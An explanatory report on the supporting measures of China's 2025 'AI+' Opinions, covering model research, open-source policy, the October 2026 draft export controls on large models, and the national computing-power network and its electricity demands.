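# The Supporting Measures in China's AI+ Opinions of 2025: Models, Open Source, Computing Power, Data, Talent and Finance

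## What are the AI+ Opinions, and what do they ask for?

In August 2025 China's State Council, the cabinet headed by the premier, published a plan to spread artificial intelligence through the economy, public services and government offices. Its full title is "Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the 'Artificial Intelligence+' Initiative". "AI+", or "AI Plus", is the government's name for the programme of applying AI to manufacturing, medicine and nearly every other branch of national life. Most of the document covers where people should use AI. A shorter third part covers what that use depends on, such as models, data, computing power, skilled people and money.

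The State Council signed the Opinions on 21 August as Document No. 11 of 2025 and released them on 26 August, according to the translator's notes to the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, dates the approval to 31 July. In Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (2025), an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, gave the reasons for the Opinions: people disagreed about the role of AI, supply did not match demand, and products met obstacles in the "last mile" before real use. These problems concern applying AI more than inventing it, and the Opinions have the same emphasis.

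### The legal weight of "opinions"

"Opinions" are a standard form of Chinese policy document, in which a higher body sets goals for lower ones and leaves much of the method to them. *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*, by the legal scholar Horsley, classes laws of the National People's Congress, State Council regulations, and the rules of ministries and local governments as legislative documents. Other official documents, including the AI+ Opinions, fall outside the Legislation Law, although officials treat them as generally binding. The legal database China Justice Observer files a comparable text, the State Council's *Guiding Opinions on Deepening the "Internet + Advanced Manufacturing Industry"* (2017), under "government policy".

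The State Council addressed the AI+ Opinions to provincial governments and its own ministries, which have to turn them into plans, usually with funding provided under other documents. A company that ignores the Opinions breaks no law. In the part on supporting measures, the State Council mostly uses soft verbs ("support", "encourage", "promote" and "explore") and sets no penalties.

### The goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035

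The six fields of application are science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. By 2027 the State Council wants AI broadly and deeply integrated with all six, and the adoption rate of "new generation" smart devices and intelligent agents to exceed 70%. By 2030 the rate should exceed 90%, and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. By 2035 China should have fully entered an intelligent economy and society, but this goal has no numerical target. Smart devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. An intelligent agent is a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks for its user.

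The State Council does not specify a denominator for either percentage. It could mean the share of people who own such a device, the share of firms that run an agent, or the share of new phones with AI built in, and each would give a different figure. The list of things to count is also open-ended, because in the Chinese original, 国务院 (2025), it ends with 等 ("and so on"), which the English translation omits.

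Chinese officials have defined other targets more precisely than this. An annex to the government's plan for 5G mobile networks, *关键任务指标* ("Key task indicators"), sets a goal of 85% for personal adoption and defines the rate as 5G mobile subscribers divided by the national population. It also specifies which users in the billing system count as subscribers, and defines a separate rate for large and medium-sized industrial firms, with its own denominator.

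Figures released in September 2026 by the China Internet Network Information Center, which surveys internet use, show how much the choice matters. According to 央视新闻's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！* (2026), a state television report, more than 700 million people in China, a little over 50%, used generative AI by the middle of the year. Among larger manufacturers, a little over 30% used AI. China was about 20 percentage points short of its 2027 goal by the first measure and about 40 short by the second. A count of smartphone owners might put it much closer. In 2026, MIIT, the ministry for industry and telecommunications, and other departments launched national standards that define AI devices and sort them into grades, as 赛迪研究院 (the research institute CCID) reported. The standards help to settle what counts as a smart device, but they do not specify whose use to count or cover agents.

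### The eight supporting measures

The third part of the Opinions continues the numbering of the six fields, so its measures run from 7 to 14.

| No. | Subject | What the State Council wants |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Models | More basic research, cheaper ways to train and run models, and better tests of their abilities |
| 8 | Data | High-quality datasets, suitable property and copyright rules, and rewards for those who supply data |
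| 9 | Computing power | Chinese AI chips, very large computing clusters, and a network to share "intelligent compute", meaning capacity built for AI |
| 10 | Application environment | Shared pilot bases, firms that sell AI as a service, and tolerance of failed trials |
| 11 | Open source | Communities that share models, tools and datasets, with academic credit for contributors |
| 12 | Talent | AI teaching at every level, more specialists, and equity or stock options to keep them |
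| 13 | Money and law | More public funding, "patient capital" that can wait many years for a return, and AI legislation |
| 14 | Security | Risk monitoring, emergency response, and rules that vary with the type and degree of risk |

Measure 11 came months after the Chinese company DeepSeek won worldwide attention with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese policy texts usually count such models as open source.

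The State Council names no sum of money, deadline or numerical target in these eight measures. It asks for "a number of" pilot bases and for stronger fiscal support, without saying how many bases, how much support or from whose budget. The measures as written therefore set no standard that anyone could fail to meet, so judging them requires looking at what ministries and provinces later promised and what they built.

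Measure 10 is meant to help turn models that work in demonstrations into ones that a factory or hospital can rely on, mainly through national AI application pilot bases. At these bases, many firms share the cost of pilot testing, the stage between the laboratory and full production. GMT8 Press' *National artificial intelligence test base landed in Jinan* (2026) described one for industrial software, on which construction began in June 2026, as a public "driving school": developers get a simulated workshop, a pool of computing power and an industrial dataset, and try their software under realistic conditions before it enters a factory. The State Council also wants more companies to sell "Model as a Service" and "Agent as a Service", so that customers pay to use a model or agent that the supplier runs. It also asks for better "trial-and-error and fault tolerance" systems, in effect rules that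 keep an honest failure from counting against the people who tried. This probably matters most in state-owned firms and public offices, where a manager may gain little from a successful experiment and have to answer for a failed one. The Opinions do not specify which failures to excuse or who decides.

Measure 14 covers the security of algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications. The State Council names three weaknesses of AI models: opaque workings, "hallucinations" (false output that reads like fact) and algorithmic bias. It calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, along with "categorized and graded management", under which regulators sort AI systems by type and risk and apply stricter rules to the riskier ones. The Opinions don't list the grades. In October 2026 the economist Pan Helin, a member of an MIIT expert committee, proposed some in 张 (2026), *再提“人工智能+”！国务院最新部署*.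 Under this proposal, AI in medicine, finance, energy and government would need safety tests and registration before launch, while office and entertainment tools would face lighter supervision. Chongqing had already adopted the same principle in a July 2026 plan, with strict entry requirements for high-risk uses and leniency for low-risk ones, but had left the classification of uses for later.

### From the Opinions to ministry and provincial plans

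The State Council gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI+ and told every region and department to adapt it to local conditions. Measure 10 asked for better guidelines on "scenarios", the Chinese policy term for concrete uses such as inspecting a mine. More than fourteen months later, in November 2026, detailed plans for key industries and a guide classifying application scenarios were still to come. The NDRC official Wang Ruomeng said the commission would produce both, according to 第一财经's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026). Wang gave priority to dangerous, dirty and exhausting work, such as mining, work at heights and disaster relief.

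Numerical targets appear one level down, in MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). MIIT and seven other bodies, including the NDRC and the National Data Administration, which handles data policy and the national computing network, completed the document on 25 December 2025 and posted it on 7 January. By 2027 they want three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing, 1,000 "high-level" industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets, 500 typical application scenarios and 1,000 benchmark enterprises. They also apply measures 10 and 14 to manufacturing, with pilot bases in key sectors and a graded system for managing agents, for which they plan to explore registration and identity checks. An auditor could count most of these things but would learn little about use from the count, since a thousand agents can exist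 without any factory working better. Whether an agent is "high-level" is also a matter of judgement.

The National Energy Administration (国家能源局) went into more detail in *关于发布“人工智能+”能源高价值场景清单和组织开展试点申报工作的通知* (2026), a notice to provinces and central state firms. The notice turns the Opinions' phrase about opening up scenarios into an application process. It lists 51 scenarios, among them generating and assessing plans for the power grid. An energy company that has such a scenario and is willing to open it up finds an AI supplier, writes a plan with it and applies for pilot status. Provincial energy departments and the headquarters of central energy firms may each nominate up to ten projects.

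Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes provincial and city governments that compete for talent and invest in the sectors the central government favours. 环球网's *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展"人工智能+"有何新动向?*, a survey of provincial work reports in January 2026, shows that Henan promised faster work on its national pilot bases for medicine and farming, and that Beijing proposed to build a national base of its own.

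### Chongqing's early targets

Chongqing, a provincial-level municipality in the south-west, issued its own plan on 13 December 2025, less than four months after the national text. 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) ("Chongqing action plan for promoting AI+") keeps the six fields and has eight supports of its own, giving finance a separate entry and moving the pilot bases under models. It lists the bureaus responsible after each task. The executive vice-mayor convenes the coordinating group, whose office is in the city's development and reform commission, which has the same role locally as the NDRC has nationally.

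The published plan contains no budget. Officials are to "actively" seek national funds for good projects, and the finance bureau is to pool the city's own funds. One clause directly changes the incentives of the city's state-owned firms. When the city reviews their performance, it will count AI spending booked as research as profit. A firm that earns 100 million yuan before spending 10 million on AI research would still be credited with 100 million, so the spending would not hurt its managers in the review.

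Chongqing's adoption targets are ahead of the national schedule. The city aims for over 70% by 2026, a year before the country as a whole, and over 80% by 2027, when the national goal is still 70%. It uses the State Council's open-ended wording and adds no method of measurement. Seven months later, the city issued a longer plan, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), with a table of 13 indicators. The table gives a 2025 value for the number of AI companies (392) but only a dash for adoption, next to a 2030 target of 90%. The city had set a target of 70% within about a year without publishing a starting figure, and it still has to build the statistical system for tracking its main AI indicators.

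The same table marks the adoption rate as "expected", which in Chinese planning means a direction to work towards. Only two indicators are "binding", meaning the city has firmly committed to them: illegal content may make up at most 5% of training data, and at least 90% of what models generate must pass content checks.

Chongqing may have grounds for confidence, as its officials cite rich data, solid computing capacity and a complete industrial base. But a city bidding for national money and pilot bases has reason to look keen, and setting a target that nobody can measure is an easy way to do so. Local numbers will probably overstate how fast AI is spreading. The race for visible projects causes problems too. Chongqing is building a national pilot base for human-resources services and planning others in fields from medical insurance to river shipping. In *抓好AI应用中试基地建设*, a commentary in the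 state newspaper Economic Daily, 徐 and 潘 (2026) found bases across the country with overlapping functions and no clear way to earn money, which they attribute to weak links with industry and its needs. They advise regions with a thin industrial base to use their neighbours' facilities first.

### The State Council meeting of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council executive meeting that heard a report on the progress of AI+. Xinhua's official account, *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), gives no figures from that report but lists the supports on which ministers want more work: key technologies and algorithms, the coordination of computing capacity with electricity supply, and high-quality data. On application, they called for pilot testing, joint research and a better match between supply and demand, whose mismatch the NDRC had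 complained of in 2025. They also returned to the subject of Measure 14, calling for risk assessment and for rules that differ by industry.

The Chinese version, 新华社's *李强主持召开国务院常务会议* (2026), ends its passage on technology, electricity and data with an instruction to shore up weak points and build on strengths, but doesn't identify either. Neither version mentions open source, talent or finance in its AI passage. Ministers had also discussed AI on 29 June, and Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), the June report under the same headline, says they asked for very large computing clusters and stronger support in talent and funding. Such readouts give each subject only a few sentences, so the omission in October is weak evidence that the State Council considers those supports settled.

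## How do the Opinions support AI models and open source, and how firm is that support?

On 16 October 2026, the day of that State Council meeting, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. Chinese companies had for years published the weights of such models, which anyone abroad could download for free. The State Council had encouraged this in measure 11 of the Opinions, on open source, and had asked for stronger and cheaper models in measure 7. How much the export proposal would reverse that support depends on its details and on how much the encouragement had mattered to the companies.

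### Measure 7: several routes to better models

In measure 7 the State Council supports "multi-path technology exploration" and new model architectures. It also calls for more efficient methods of training and inference (running a trained model), better performance on complex tasks, and systems for assessing what models can do. The measure will probably most affect the officials and institute directors who choose research projects. If they back an unusual design while most of the field scales up a familiar one, they can now cite a State Council document in support.

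The mixture of experts is the clearest example of an architecture that lowers costs. An ordinary model uses all its parameters on every word it reads or writes. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, the experts, and a routing component that sends each fragment of text to a few of them. Kimi K2, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time, about 3%. Computation falls accordingly, though the machine still needs enough memory for the whole model.

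*Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) from Stanford University's HAI institute and DigiChina project, explains that the design suits developers who are short of advanced chips because of US export controls. The French company Mistral had used it earlier, and DeepSeek's refined version dates from December 2024. Measure 7 therefore endorsed something the labs were already doing.

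Model assessment improves models through competition, because developers tend to fix the weaknesses that public tests expose. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has offered one such set of tests, OpenCompass, since 2023. Outside testing matters because developers often report their own scores, and Meinhardt and colleagues cite a US government evaluation in which many leading models performed differently from what their developers had reported. Separately, China requires companies whose public AI services could shape opinion to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. According to the research firm China Policy, 748 services had been filed by the end of 2025, but a filing is not evidence of a model's ability.

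### What DeepSeek's R1 changed

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 writes out intermediate steps before answering, which helps most in mathematics and programming. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US history. R1 was not the best model for every purpose, but according to Meinhardt and colleagues, users liked it because it was free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which allows almost any use, whereas the licence for V3, its December 2024 model, had limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use.

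In a September 2025 paper in Nature, DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, using 512 Nvidia H800 chips. This figure estimates the cost of renting the chips for about 147,000 chip-hours at an assumed $2 each, and covers only turning V3 into a reasoning model. By the same method, V3 itself cost about $5.6 million. The total of nearly $5.9 million excludes earlier research, failed experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. The low cost people were discussing when Nvidia's shares fell was V3's, because DeepSeek had not yet published R1's.

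Even the fuller sum was small by the standards of the leading American labs, and Nvidia had slowed down the H800 to comply with US export rules. Efficient training promised a government that could not buy enough advanced chips more output from those it had. Openness extends the saving to other developers. Gao Wen, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, wrote in February 2025 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, that developers can adapt an open model to a specialised purpose without bearing the full cost of training one. Open models can also run on a user's own machines, where a foreign government cannot switch them off.

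Public offices had begun to act on this before the State Council wrote measure 11. A March 2025 report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite found that at least 72 local government agencies had their own installations of DeepSeek models.

### Measure 11: rewarding people who share

Chinese policy texts had praised open source for years before the Opinions. The national AI plan of 2017 presented it as a way to combine the strengths of universities, industry and government. The five-year plan of March 2021 encouraged companies to open their software code and hardware designs. The foreign ministry made openness a diplomatic theme in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, in implied contrast to US export controls. Chinese writers had also seen danger in open source. Articles from 2019 and 2021, quoted by China Policy, warned that American companies controlled the main AI programming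 frameworks and that sanctions could cut Chinese users off from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. In measure 11, the State Council went beyond general praise by naming models and datasets as well as tools and by asking for rewards for contributors.

The measure calls for communities for sharing models, tools and datasets. A shared site makes it easier to find and reuse other people's work, and a domestic one protects users against losing access to a foreign one. China already has a foundation that organises such communities and sites that host their work. The OpenAtom Foundation, which Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and others founded in 2020 with MIIT's backing, takes in projects and organises the communities around them. ModelScope hosts models, and Gitee hosts code. The two sites are far smaller than their American counterparts. China Policy puts ModelScope at around 170,000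 models, against more than 2 million on Hugging Face, and Gitee at around 14 million users, against GitHub's 150 million.

The State Council encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards course credit and staff achievements. Without such recognition, a lecturer who spends a year maintaining a widely used program may have no paper to show a promotion committee, and a student who does the same may fall behind on coursework. Most Chinese universities answer to the state, so encouragement influences them more than it would a private company. Since 2020 the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has run a summer programme that pays students to complete tasks for open-source projects, but cash does less for a career than a degree or a promotion. Each university would also have to decide which work qualifies, and a committee that only counts contributions will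 get many trivial ones.

The State Council could cite Alibaba's Qwen models as an example of a project with international influence. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model. openEuler, a server operating system backed by Huawei and OpenAtom, has done better within China, where it accounted for 57.3% of new server installations in 2025, up from 50.2% the year before.

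China Policy objects that the state is undermining open source while trying to promote it. Open source thrives on light, dispersed and international governance, but Beijing keeps adding official bodies and rules. OpenAtom's chair since March 2026 spent two decades at MIIT. A national standard for open-source licences came into force in March 2025, and the central bank has issued standards for open-source software in finance. The internet regulator's clean-up campaigns now cover open-source sites, which risk penalties if they fail to verify users' identities or to remove problematic models promptly. China Policy expects these requirements to burden small firms and individual developers most.

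Some of these institutions solve real problems. A ministry may hesitate to depend on software that one company controls, and a foundation makes the purchase easier to defend. The licence standard is voluntary, and China Policy gives no figures for developers leaving. The penalties for host sites are the most serious part of the objection. They burden the domestic communities that measure 11 is meant to build, while the big labs can keep publishing on Hugging Face. Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute has argued that open-source AI should face lighter rules because its users find flaws faster. Alibaba would benefit from such rules, but the argument fits the aims of measure 11 better than the campaigns do.

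### Did companies or the state choose openness?

On one account, companies published their model weights for their own reasons and the state followed. DeepSeek's history supports this. The company seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only after V3 had attracted attention. Publishing wins a lab credibility among researchers and brings in users, who may later pay for other services. It also puts pressure on rivals. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, yet the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, two months before the Opinions. Officials had praised open source since 2017, but Baidu apparently changed course because free competitors were succeeding.

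Meinhardt and colleagues give the state more credit, concluding that its support played a "substantial role", though not the only one. The state trained engineers, paid for public AI research and helped build computing capacity. State entities invested in Z.ai, a leading open-weight developer formerly called Zhipu, and some local governments now fund groups that work with open-source communities.

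Most of this support would have helped a closed lab just as much, so it explains why China has strong models better than why companies release them openly. The brief reports that the state has mainly encouraged a favourable environment and has rarely subsidised open-weight developers directly. Its claim that the state played a "substantial role" is therefore persuasive for Chinese AI in general but weaker for the decision to release models openly, for which the local funds are the most direct evidence.

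Alibaba's strategy also suggests the decision is commercial. It is China's leading cloud provider, and Meinhardt and colleagues describe how it markets its open Qwen models as the core of systems it adapts for companies and governments. Customers who build on Qwen may then pay to run their systems on Alibaba's cloud. Measure 11 would not oblige Alibaba to keep publishing open models if doing so stopped being profitable.

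### How widely people use Chinese open models

In July 2026 MIIT put downloads of Chinese open-source models at 10 billion. The figure is evidence of great activity, but it cannot be converted into a number of users because every transfer of a model's files counts as a download. A company whose servers fetch the files at every restart can produce thousands of downloads, while another may download a model once and serve a million customers.

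The Stanford brief uses a narrower measure, the share of all downloads on Hugging Face. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers received 17.1% of them and American developers 15.8%, with the remaining two-thirds going to everyone else. The count leaves out ModelScope and other sites. Derivative models are probably a better sign of use, since making one takes some work. In September 2025, 63% of the new derivatives on Hugging Face had a Chinese base model, though that figure covers only one month and many of those derivatives may have few users.

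AKE Group's *China* (2026) reports that in July 2026 independent evaluators ranked Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Performance on such tests may differ from usefulness at work. Even so, a gap this small leaves many users with little reason to pay for a closed model. It can also make a government more concerned about who else is downloading the open model.

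### The talks of summer 2026

In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign that Beijing would soon turn against open weights, but warned that a security threat could quickly change its position. They also mentioned reports of travel restrictions on some DeepSeek executives. About six months later, officials began private talks on restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reported that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and stressed that officials had decided nothing.

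Reuters reported on the talks on 7 July 2026. According to a summary by the risk consultancy RANE, *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), the restrictions might have covered both open-weight and closed models, and officials also discussed making leaks of proprietary model technology a national security offence. As context, RANE adds that Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, and that on 12 June the US government had blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. Two weeks after the Reuters report, the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry was leading the consultations and that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu were taking part, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data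 and Chip Technology* reported that the proposals also extended to chip designs and foreign takeovers.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, in the middle of these talks. According to AKE Group, Moonshot called the 2.8-trillion-parameter model the largest open-weight system yet. The next day Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and urged countries to encourage open source and sharing. Xi also called for control over AI that month, so officials could cite him to support either publishing a powerful model or holding it back.

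In August, Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had been predicting a forced closure since R1, but open releases had continued. Webster also co-wrote the Stanford brief.

### The export proposal of October 2026

The proposal would revise China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Companies may not export the technologies in one part of the catalogue and face restrictions on those in the other, according to a translation of the 2025 edition by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In the official announcement, which Xinhua carried in full, the commerce and science ministries propose adding 40 technologies. Of these, 23 concern AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

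AI models with more than 2 trillion parameters would go on the restricted list, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Whatever a model's size, the ministries would ban its export if a company trained it on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and then used it to provide services. They would restrict its export if it was trained on "important data", one class lower. The ministries would also ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities.

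The rules for a company with a restricted model depend on how the model leaves China. The table is based on the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, which Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reproduces.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Has already made the technology public through open source | No control |
| Publishes new technology as open source | Automatic licence |
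| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs the model on other servers abroad | Export licence |
| Installs a lightweight version on users' own devices | No control |
| Sells access through a website, an app or a programming interface | No control |

Published weights are therefore safe, including those of models over the size limit. New ones would need a licence, which the ministry says it would grant more or less automatically on filing. That concession probably does not cover the banned technologies. If a lab trained a model on core data, calling the release open source would presumably not make it legal.

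According to 新华社, the ministry's spokesman called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any particular country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presented it as part of the contest with Washington. Both descriptions can be true, since the ministries revise the catalogue regularly and the list of AI technologies clearly reflects the summer's worries. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that officials had also consulted leading firms on earlier drafts and adjusted some AI entries to suit them.

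One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they export any listed technology, including by licensing it for use abroad. They must state the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. These requirements make little sense for a file anyone can download. Yuyuan Tantian nevertheless reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration and gone on to publish and license their technology. Foreign users already had access to DeepSeek's models, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), so registration was not DeepSeek's first permission to operate abroad. At about the same time, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available for download, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

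Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November 2026. The duty to register lasts until the ministries adopt the revised catalogue and bring it into force.

In one respect, the draft supports open source more firmly than the Opinions do, because it would write a specific concession into export rules, whereas measure 11 offers only encouragement. But it would also require companies to get permission for something they used to do freely. The ministries could later tighten control by removing open source from the cases that qualify for an automatic licence, and they have said they will keep adjusting the catalogue. The size limit will also apply to more models as they grow. Moonshot's largest model went from 1 trillion to 2.8 trillion parameters in a year.

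Support looks firm for the smaller models that most factories, hospitals and offices need, because the AI+ programme depends on cheap models and few of the smaller ones come near the limit. Support is conditional for the most capable models, especially those that are good at finding security flaws. The condition has been easy to meet so far, since DeepSeek and MiniMax needed less than a week to register and publish.

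## How is China trying to pool its computing power, and is it working?

Factories and hospitals need computers to run even a free model, and labs need thousands of advanced chips in one place to train a better one. China has built a great deal of computing capacity, but it belongs to many owners, uses chips that often can't run the same software, and is often far from customers. In measure 9 of the Opinions, the State Council asks for better chips and ways to pool the scattered machines into a single supply.

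### What measure 9 asks for

The measure begins with Chinese AI chips and their software. Developers use compilers and code libraries to run programs on a chip, and most AI developers are used to Nvidia's, known as CUDA. Few will switch to a Chinese chip with good hardware but poor software, so the State Council asks for both good chips and good software.

It also wants "ultra-large-scale" clusters, in which thousands of chips train one model together. The chips constantly exchange results, so they have to sit close together on very fast links. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), MIIT's think tank, says that training a large general model from scratch takes a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips, with a speed measured in EFLOPS (10^18 operations a second). Adapting or running a model takes a centre with a speed in the hundreds of PFLOPS (10^15 operations a second).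 A network of small centres can therefore serve many users, but it can't replace a large cluster for training a leading model.

The rest of measure 9 covers how China uses the computing capacity it builds. The State Council wants to site data centres better, make the national compute network more complete, match supply and demand more closely, and standardise cloud services, which let customers rent computing power instead of maintaining their own machines.

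### From western data centres to a national network

Measure 9 mostly endorsed work that was already under way on a national computing network. In 2022 the government launched East-West Compute Transfer to steer computing work from the east, where demand is high and building is expensive, to the west, where land and energy are plentiful. A 2023 plan from the NDRC and other departments then called for an integrated national network. MIIT later set dates in its *算力互联互通行动计划* ("Action plan for compute interconnection"), with common standards and identifiers due by 2026 and basic interconnection of the country's public computing capacity by 2028.

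In April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior decision-making body, named computing as one of six infrastructure networks for the state to plan, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, underground city pipes and logistics. Xinhua describes this as raising computing from a support for one industry to infrastructure on a level with water and electricity.

Officials call the layout "8+10+3". The eight hub regions are Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area, Chengdu-Chongqing, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. The ten clusters are concentrations of large data centres within the hubs. In the three compute-electricity zones, officials plan computing and power supply together. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that the hubs held more than 80% of the country's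 intelligent compute by March 2026. Compute is therefore concentrated in the hubs, but it has not necessarily moved west, since the hubs include the richest parts of the east.

### How a job reaches a distant data centre

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to adapt a model to its own records and can wait a day for the result. A technical plan posted by Shanghai's government, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* ("Construction plan for national compute interconnection nodes"), describes the systems that would handle the job. A data centre in Gansu registers its machines. One system gives them a standard label, and another connects them through a common interface, so that the platform has a record of what is available. The company places its order through a service centre, and a selection system searches the labels and recommends a site. According to Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling product,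 the choice depends on the job's urgency, budget and chip requirements. The company's data and program then travel to Gansu by fibre, and the machines there run the job and send back the result.

People's Daily (2026) points out that this network carries data and tasks, not computing power itself, although officials like to compare it to a power grid. A program written for Nvidia's chips may need weeks of rewriting before it runs well on Huawei's, whereas electricity from any plant will run any appliance. If the idle machines in Gansu have the wrong chips, a company can't use them even though the platform can find them.

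Distance is a smaller problem for most jobs. People's Daily reported in September 2026 that the network delay from every province to the eight hubs was below 20 milliseconds by the end of 2025. That is short enough for a chatbot and doesn't matter for a training run that lasts days, though remote surgery needs a closer machine. Moving the data can take much longer. Sending 100 terabytes of records over a line of 10 gigabits a second would take at least 22 hours.

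Ownership may be the hardest obstacle. A city that paid for a data centre has little reason to send local customers elsewhere, and it will want a share of the income when outsiders use its machines. Zhang told People's Daily that three matters still had to be settled in practice: how to dispatch computing, whether to have a single dispatcher, and how to divide the profits. Pricing is difficult too, because costs vary widely with a centre's age, equipment, power supply and network, as Zhao Xiaofang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences explains in Economic Daily's *加快构建全国一体化算力网* (2026).

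### Monitoring has run ahead of dispatch

Two agencies run separate platforms. The National Data Administration has a test platform for monitoring and dispatching computing power, which Wang and Wu saw at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. In early June 2026 it covered 1,370 EFLOPS, or about 72% of China's intelligent computing power. Xinhua rounded this to about 70% in July, and People's Daily reported a share of over 60% in September.

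The platform's share fell because its monitored capacity grew by 6% while the national total grew by 16%. The June percentage is consistent with a national total of 1,882 EFLOPS, the figure for March. By late August the platform covered 1,450 EFLOPS, according to Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), and the latest national total was 2,185 EFLOPS, which gives a share of 66%. If the platform added no capacity in September, its share fell to 56% by the end of that month.

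Monitoring computing facilities is also much easier than scheduling jobs on them. At the end of 2025 the platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could schedule jobs on only 110 EFLOPS, according to the National Data Administration's annual report, as summarised in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That was about 7% of the national total. More than 20 dispatching organisations had joined the platform by late August 2026, so the share may now be higher.

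MIIT's own China Computing Platform linked ten provincial-level regions in August 2025 and all 31 by September 2026, when the industry's annual conference announced that the country had achieved "integrated" monitoring. A link to each region doesn't guarantee that every data centre there reports to the platform. The platform's marketplace has more than 10,000 registered business users, over 200 suppliers and some 2,000 products, according to Xinhua. These figures don't include how much computing users have bought, which would be the best test of whether the marketplace matches supply with demand.

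The physical network has grown. The industry built more than 70 high-capacity corridors around the hubs in two years, but MIIT credits them with only a 10% improvement in network performance between the relevant hubs.

### Computing and electricity

China's computing centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity in 2025, or 1.6% of national consumption. The National Energy Administration expects them to use 800 billion kWh by 2030, about 6% of consumption, according to Xinhua. Their demand would have to grow by an average of 126 billion kWh a year, about three-quarters of their total use in 2025.

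The west's main attraction is cheap power. Green electricity in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kWh, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kWh, which would cost about 307 million yuan at that price. Each increase of 0.1 yuan per kWh would add about 88 million yuan. Inner Mongolia is also cold enough for natural cooling during almost ten months of the year, and its network delay to Beijing is at most 5 milliseconds.

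Compute-electricity coordination involves timing as well as location. Planners try to finish data centres and power lines at the same time, and operators try to run flexible jobs when power is plentiful. At a data centre in Huailai, north-west of Beijing, the operator takes on more work when wind and solar output is high and relies on batteries when it falls. In Zhongwei, Ningxia, a solar farm supplies a computing park through four dedicated lines. A China Mobile manager puts the saving there at 100 million yuan a year compared with a site on the east coast.

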